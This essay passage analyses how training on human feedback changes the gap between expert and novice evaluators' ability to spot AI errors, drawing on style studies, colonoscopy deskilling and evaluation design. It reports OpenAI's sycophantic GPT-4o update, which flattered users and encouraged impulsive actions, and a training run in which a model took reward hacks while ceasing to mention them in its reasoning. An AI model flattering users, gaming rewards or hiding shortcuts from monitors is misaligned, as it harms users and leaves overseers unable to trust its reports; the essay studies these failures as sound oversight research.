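After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI passages, and their preferences no longer differed significantly. But the 2025 paper, which had 516 lay readers instead of 131, still found statistically significant differences for both quality and style. Its statistical model predicts that experts would choose the fine-tuned AI passage 58% of the time for quality and 74% for style, compared with 70% and 80% for lay readers.

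The two results are compatible. The 2026 paper compared majority verdicts on only 90 pairs of passages, so its 6.7-point gap has a margin of error of about 14 points. A comparison that small could easily miss a real difference of 12 points.

Majority voting also made the original gap look larger. The odds ratios reported by Chakrabarty and colleagues imply that an individual expert preferred the prompted human passage about 73.5% of the time. If three such experts vote independently, the majority prefers it 82.7% of the time, which matches the figure in the table. With individual judgements, the gap in quality still falls sharply, from about 31 points to 12, but it does not disappear.

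#### Preference instead of detection

These figures measure preference, and nobody labelled the passages for errors. The models also learned from books, so the experiments can't show the effect of training on human feedback. Even the comparison over time is imperfect, because three prompted models imitated 50 authors, while one fine-tuned model imitated 30.

Lay readers often rewarded writing that flowed well or was easy to follow, while experts paid more attention to the narrator's voice, imagery and sentence structure. When judging an imitation of David Foster Wallace, one lay reader complained that the sentences were unbearably long. Wallace is known for long sentences, so an expert might have counted them in the imitation's favour.

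Still, the papers may show a gap that narrowed because a model lost the faults that experts noticed. Prompted passages contained clichés and other habits of AI writing, which made experts less likely to choose them. An automatic detector identified 97% of the prompted passages as machine-written, but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues also found that, after fine-tuning, clichés no longer explained a significant part of the experts' choices. If clichés count as errors that mainly experts notice, fine-tuning reduced the experts' advantage by removing what they were good at spotting, much as expert feedback did in the opening example. It is unknown whether the fine-tuned passages had other faults that neither group noticed.

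### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update became known for its sycophancy, or excessive eagerness to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

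The training had used a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the company believes the new reward probably made the sycophancy worse. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI does not report testing each change separately.

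Before the release, OpenAI ran A/B tests, in which a small group of users tries the new version while others keep the old one. Users seemed to like the update, and OpenAI's automated evaluations also generally looked good. But some of its expert testers, who were experienced model designers, said the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive response and later said this was "the wrong call".

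This looks like a detection gap that widened after training on lay feedback. However, the testers did not identify sycophancy as the problem. Some were more concerned about the model's tone and style, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. If evaluators had to name the error, the expert detection rate might have been close to zero. Counting vague unease as detection would give a higher rate, but OpenAI doesn't say how many testers felt uneasy or how often they feel uneasy about models that turn out to be fine, so we can't calculate a detection rate or a false alarm rate.

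Users weren't asked to find errors either. A thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer, and people can enjoy flattery even when they recognise it. If an answer encourages an impulsive decision, the effects may appear only after the person has rated it. In the days after the release, OpenAI concluded from early usage, user feedback and other signals that the model was not behaving as intended. Lay people may have noticed the problem once many more of them were using the model, or once they could describe it in their own words instead of choosing between two buttons.

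OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would block releases over concerns about a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. This lets experts act on suspicions they can't yet measure, but their false alarm rate is unknown, so nobody knows how many good updates the policy might delay.

### Shortcuts that a model stops mentioning

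A penalty for visible faults can also make a model hide them from an automated monitor. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacks, shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, also affected the model's written reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the use of words related to hacking fell by 61%, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

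If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. A selection effect like the one in the opening example would have left the number of unmentioned hacks unchanged. In a similar run without pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate, which suggests that the pressure caused the change. No human evaluators took part, so these figures don't show whether experts or novices would have noticed the hacks in the finished work.

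### Separating easier errors from better-hidden ones

Wen and colleagues had one group of evaluators judge model answers from before and after RLHF. The two papers on literary style compared two groups, but measured their preferences rather than their ability to detect errors. To measure how feedback training changes the gap, a researcher would combine these designs by having experts and novices look for errors in the same model's answers at several stages of training.

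The researcher would ask the model the same questions at each stage and record which ones it gets wrong. Using the original wrong answers, they would measure the gap between expert and novice detection rates twice, first on all the questions the model originally got wrong and then on only those it still gets wrong after training. The difference between the two results comes from selection, meaning which errors training removed. They would then measure the gap on the model's new wrong answers to the remaining questions. Any further change comes from how the new answers differ from the old ones.

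Suppose the detection rates are as follows.

| Answers tested | Novices | Experts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong answers before training | 60% | 90% | 30 points |
| Old answers to questions that the model still gets wrong after training | 45% | 85% | 40 points |
| New answers to those same questions | 30% | 75% | 45 points |

The gap has widened by 15 points. Ten of those points come from selection, because the model has stopped making the errors that novices found easiest to notice. The other 5 come from changes in the wrong answers themselves. The novices' detection rate for these answers has fallen by 15 points and the experts' by 10, so the 5-point increase in the gap greatly understates how much harder the answers have become to spot.

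In tasks such as programming, new answers to the same questions may contain different mistakes, so the researcher would also need to compare the bugs and use a separate row for questions that the model used to get right but now gets wrong. A second model, trained on true correctness, would help show whether human feedback caused the changes, as it did for Wen and colleagues.

Evaluators shouldn't judge two answers to the same question, because the first could help them with the second. Dividing the answers among many people solves this but requires a larger sample. If the stages of training are months apart, the researcher should also repeat some of the old answers in every round, to check that the evaluators haven't changed.

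## How changes in the evaluators move the gap

If experts detect 80% of a model's errors and novices detect 50%, the gap is 30 points. It falls to 20 points if the novices learn to detect 60%, or if the experts fall out of practice and detect only 70%. The errors are as well hidden as before in both cases, although only the first change is an improvement. The gap can also change if a researcher recruits a different kind of "expert" for a later measurement.

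### Novices who learn

A few minutes of training did little to help readers recognise text from early language models. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers whether stories, news articles and recipes were written by a person or by GPT-3. Untrained crowdworkers were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Accuracy was 52% for a group that first read advice about what to look for, 55% for one that practised on three texts and saw the answer with an explanation after each, and 53% for one that compared three pairs of human and machine texts. Only the gain from practice was significant, and only when the three kinds of text were pooled.

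A small gain in accuracy can go with a larger change in the detection rate. Averaged over the three kinds of text, untrained readers recognised 36% of GPT-3's texts, and readers who had practised recognised 50%. The results imply that the false alarm rate rose only from about 35% to 38%. Against a fixed group of experts, the gap would have shrunk by 14 points after practice on three texts. Part of the rise in detection came from a change in response bias, because untrained readers had underestimated GPT-3 and attributed about 65% of all texts to people.

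Long experience seems to help much more. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired nine freelancers to judge 60 articles, half by human journalists and half by GPT-4o, and gave them no training or feedback. Four of the freelancers didn't use language models, or used them only for tasks other than writing. They recognised 56.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones. The other five, who often used language models for writing, recognised 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones.

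The 36-point gap understates the difference between these groups. The first group was mostly guessing, with a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.1, compared with about 3.2 for the frequent users. Russell and colleagues noticed the first of the five frequent users because of an almost perfect score, which could have been luck. But they recruited the other four for their similar backgrounds, and all four did about as well.

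These people detected AI authorship, not errors. They looked for words that AI models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", and for formulaic structures, neither of which shows whether an article's facts are right. Frequent use of AI models may also teach people to recognize AI writing better than it teaches them to find errors, because someone who edits ChatGPT's drafts knows that ChatGPT wrote them but may never find out which statements were false.

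Skill acquired this way can also depend on the model. One of the five recognised at least 87% of GPT-4o's articles but only 17% of those by o1-Pro, a newer OpenAI model. The other four still recognised at least 90%. That one person's result lowered the group's average from 92.7% to 79.3%. A researcher with five experts could therefore see the gap shrink by 13 points because one of them had learned to look for patterns that the new model's writing lacked.

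#### Attempts to teach the skill

Recent trials of training have had mixed results. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, gave 32 intelligence analysts 30 minutes of training in telling real images from AI-generated ones. Accuracy rose by 9 points, mainly because the analysts became 14.2 points better at recognising real images. If half the images were AI-generated, the detection rate for those images rose by only about 4 points. A researcher who tracked the detection gap without the false alarm rate would have missed most of the improvement.

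*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) had people rank items for a survival scenario with advice from an AI assistant. A lesson in AI literacy had no significant effect on the accuracy of their final rankings. People who started with better rankings received better advice, and the advice was worse when the assistant repeated more of the person's own mistakes. If novices and experts each talk to an assistant, they may see different errors, and the novices may get back the mistakes they are least able to recognise. A study of the gap should therefore show everyone the same saved answers.

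Practice with an AI assistant may not carry over to work without one. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a chatbot helped people judge news items in three sessions over four weeks. The chatbot improved their accuracy while they used it, but their accuracy on new items without it declined over that period. MIT Media Lab, where the researchers work, reports that there were 67 participants and that some got worse the more they used the chatbot. People judged the new items after the assisted ones, so tiredness or boredom may have contributed.

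These trials show that a novice group's performance can improve or worsen within a single study, but none shows that people can learn to catch an AI's factual errors and still catch them months later.

### Experts who lose practice

The best-known evidence that experts can get worse comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, who had 27.6 years of experience on average and had each performed over 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen, which was on for some days and off for others.

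The researchers compared examinations without AI from about three months before and three months after the change. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier patients and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

These percentages can't be converted into detection rates in the sense used so far, because nobody knows how many patients had an adenoma. If 40% did in both periods, the doctors detected adenomas in 71% of those patients before the change and 56% after it. But if the share of patients with an adenoma fell from 40% to 31.5%, the doctors' detection rate stayed the same.

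The later group of patients was slightly younger and included more men. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the fall, but the researchers couldn't adjust for everything, and they didn't know why over a third of the patients had needed an examination. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the later period, including those with AI and those without, compared with 795 in the earlier one. Busier doctors may have hurried, but there is no record of how long they spent looking.

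Three other results make it less clear that the doctors lost skill. With the AI switched on, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they found before they had any AI. A difference between the patients or a general drop in attention could explain this. They also found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so any loss affected the less serious ones. The two centres with the highest rates at the start also had the largest falls, which Budzyń and colleagues say could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

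In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway before they had AI, while they had it, and after it was removed. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth of any type) at least 5 millimetres wide.

| Doctors | Before AI | Without AI, later | When the later examinations took place |
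|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% | While the doctors used AI on other days |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% | After the clinics had removed the AI |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 36.3% | After the clinics had removed the AI |

Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant, and the inexperienced doctors' gain almost vanished once the analysis accounted for which doctor performed each examination. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland may have been temporary, because those doctors were still using AI on other days. In that case they may have paid less attention rather than lost an ability. But the Norwegian study can't rule out a real loss, because its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about 5 points.

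The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill by using AI, so the case for such a loss is plausible but weak. Gan and Gan add evidence from aviation, where pilots who rely on automation keep their manual control skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. Checking an AI's answers is mostly thinking, so skill at it may fade too.

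Their model shows how large the effect could be. An organisation with a mediocre automated checker catches 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. With an excellent checker, the figures are 99.3% and 21.5%, because the organisation no longer finds it worthwhile to maintain its staff's skills. If novices caught 10% of the same errors without a checker, the gap would be 65 points in the first organisation and about 12 in the second. The second gap would be small because the staff had forgotten how to find the errors, so it would be wrong to infer that the errors were obvious.

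### Who gets the label

The gap can change when different people fill the groups, even if nobody's skill changes. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, local linguistics students did better than crowdworkers who called themselves experts in English. A researcher who used the students as experts one year and the self-described experts the next would see the gap with ordinary crowdworkers fall from 11.8 points to −0.5 on the same task.

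The students' lead over the crowdworkers is uncertain, because there were only seven students and the difference was not statistically significant. But the researcher had chosen them for doing well in linguistics classes, so they had already passed a kind of test.

A test of expertise has to be separate from the items used to measure the gap. The same study also selected the more accurate half of its attentive language-trained participants, who averaged 78.5%. This reasonably imitates a researcher who hires only good assistants, but some of them did well partly by luck and would probably score lower on new items.

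Researchers also can't safely use experience as a substitute for a test. In Norway, the inexperienced doctors found polyps more often than the experienced ones in all three phases. They may have searched more carefully or overestimated the size of small polyps, and they also had different patients. Recent practice may matter more than years in the job. In a study of 126 airline pilots cited by Gan and Gan, recent flying predicted performance on a manual landing approach better than total flying experience did. Researchers should therefore record the date of each expert's test and repeat the test before each round.

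The group labelled novices can change too. Suppose 10% of the crowdworkers in one year are frequent users of language models and detect AI-written articles as well as the five frequent users in Russell and colleagues' study, while the rest do as badly as the other four participants. The crowdworkers then detect 60.3% of the articles on average, 32 points less than the experts. If half of the crowdworkers are frequent users a few years later, their average rises to 74.7% and the gap shrinks to 18 points, although no individual has learned anything and the recruitment advert hasn't changed.

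### Subtracting the change in the evaluators

Researchers can correct for such changes by giving both groups the same set of old items whenever they test new items. Any change in the gap on the old items must come from the evaluators, because the items are the same. Subtracting that change from the overall change in the gap leaves the part that comes from the new outputs.

In this invented example, a researcher tests one model's errors and returns a year later with a new model's errors.

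| Round | Errors | Experts | Novices | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Old model's | 85% | 55% | 30 points |
| Second | Old model's, repeated | 80% | 65% | 15 points |
| Second | New model's | 70% | 50% | 20 points |

Without the repeated items, the researcher would see only that the gap fell from 30 points to 20. On the old errors, it fell by 15 points because the experts got worse and the novices got better, so the change due to the new outputs is −10 − (−15) = +5 points. This increase suggests that the new errors are more hidden. The two detection rates show this more directly, since both groups found fewer of the new errors than of the old ones in the same round.

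This assumes that the old items have not become familiar. Suppose that 7 points of the novices' 65% came from people who remembered the answers. Without that memory, novices would have detected 58% of the old errors, the gap on those errors would be 22 points, and the new outputs would have narrowed the gap by 2 points instead of widening it by 5. To reduce this risk, researchers should never tell evaluators the answers to the repeated items or publish them. They could also divide the old items into several equally difficult sets and show each person a different set every time.

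New recruits won't remember the items, but comparing them with last year's recruits mixes changes in people's skill with changes in who signed up. To separate the two, a researcher could retest some of last year's recruits alongside the new ones. If the new recruits do better on the old items than last year's recruits did the first time, and the retested recruits haven't improved, the pool of recruits has changed.

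The correction also assumes that changes in the evaluators affect the detection of old and new errors equally. This can fail if novices have learned the old model's typical mistakes but nothing that helps with the new model's. It can also fail because the same gain in skill raises detection rates by different amounts for errors of different difficulty. In the Rasch model, raising novices' skill from 0 to 1 adds 23 points to their detection rate for an error of difficulty 1, but only 7 points for an error of difficulty 3. The 5-point difference between new and old errors in the example therefore applies to this year's evaluators, and it might have been different for last year's.

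The old items should include sound answers too, to reveal any change in false alarms. With 200 independent judgements per group for each set of errors, the corrected change of 5 points would have a margin of error of about 13 points. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 1,300 judgements per group for each set.
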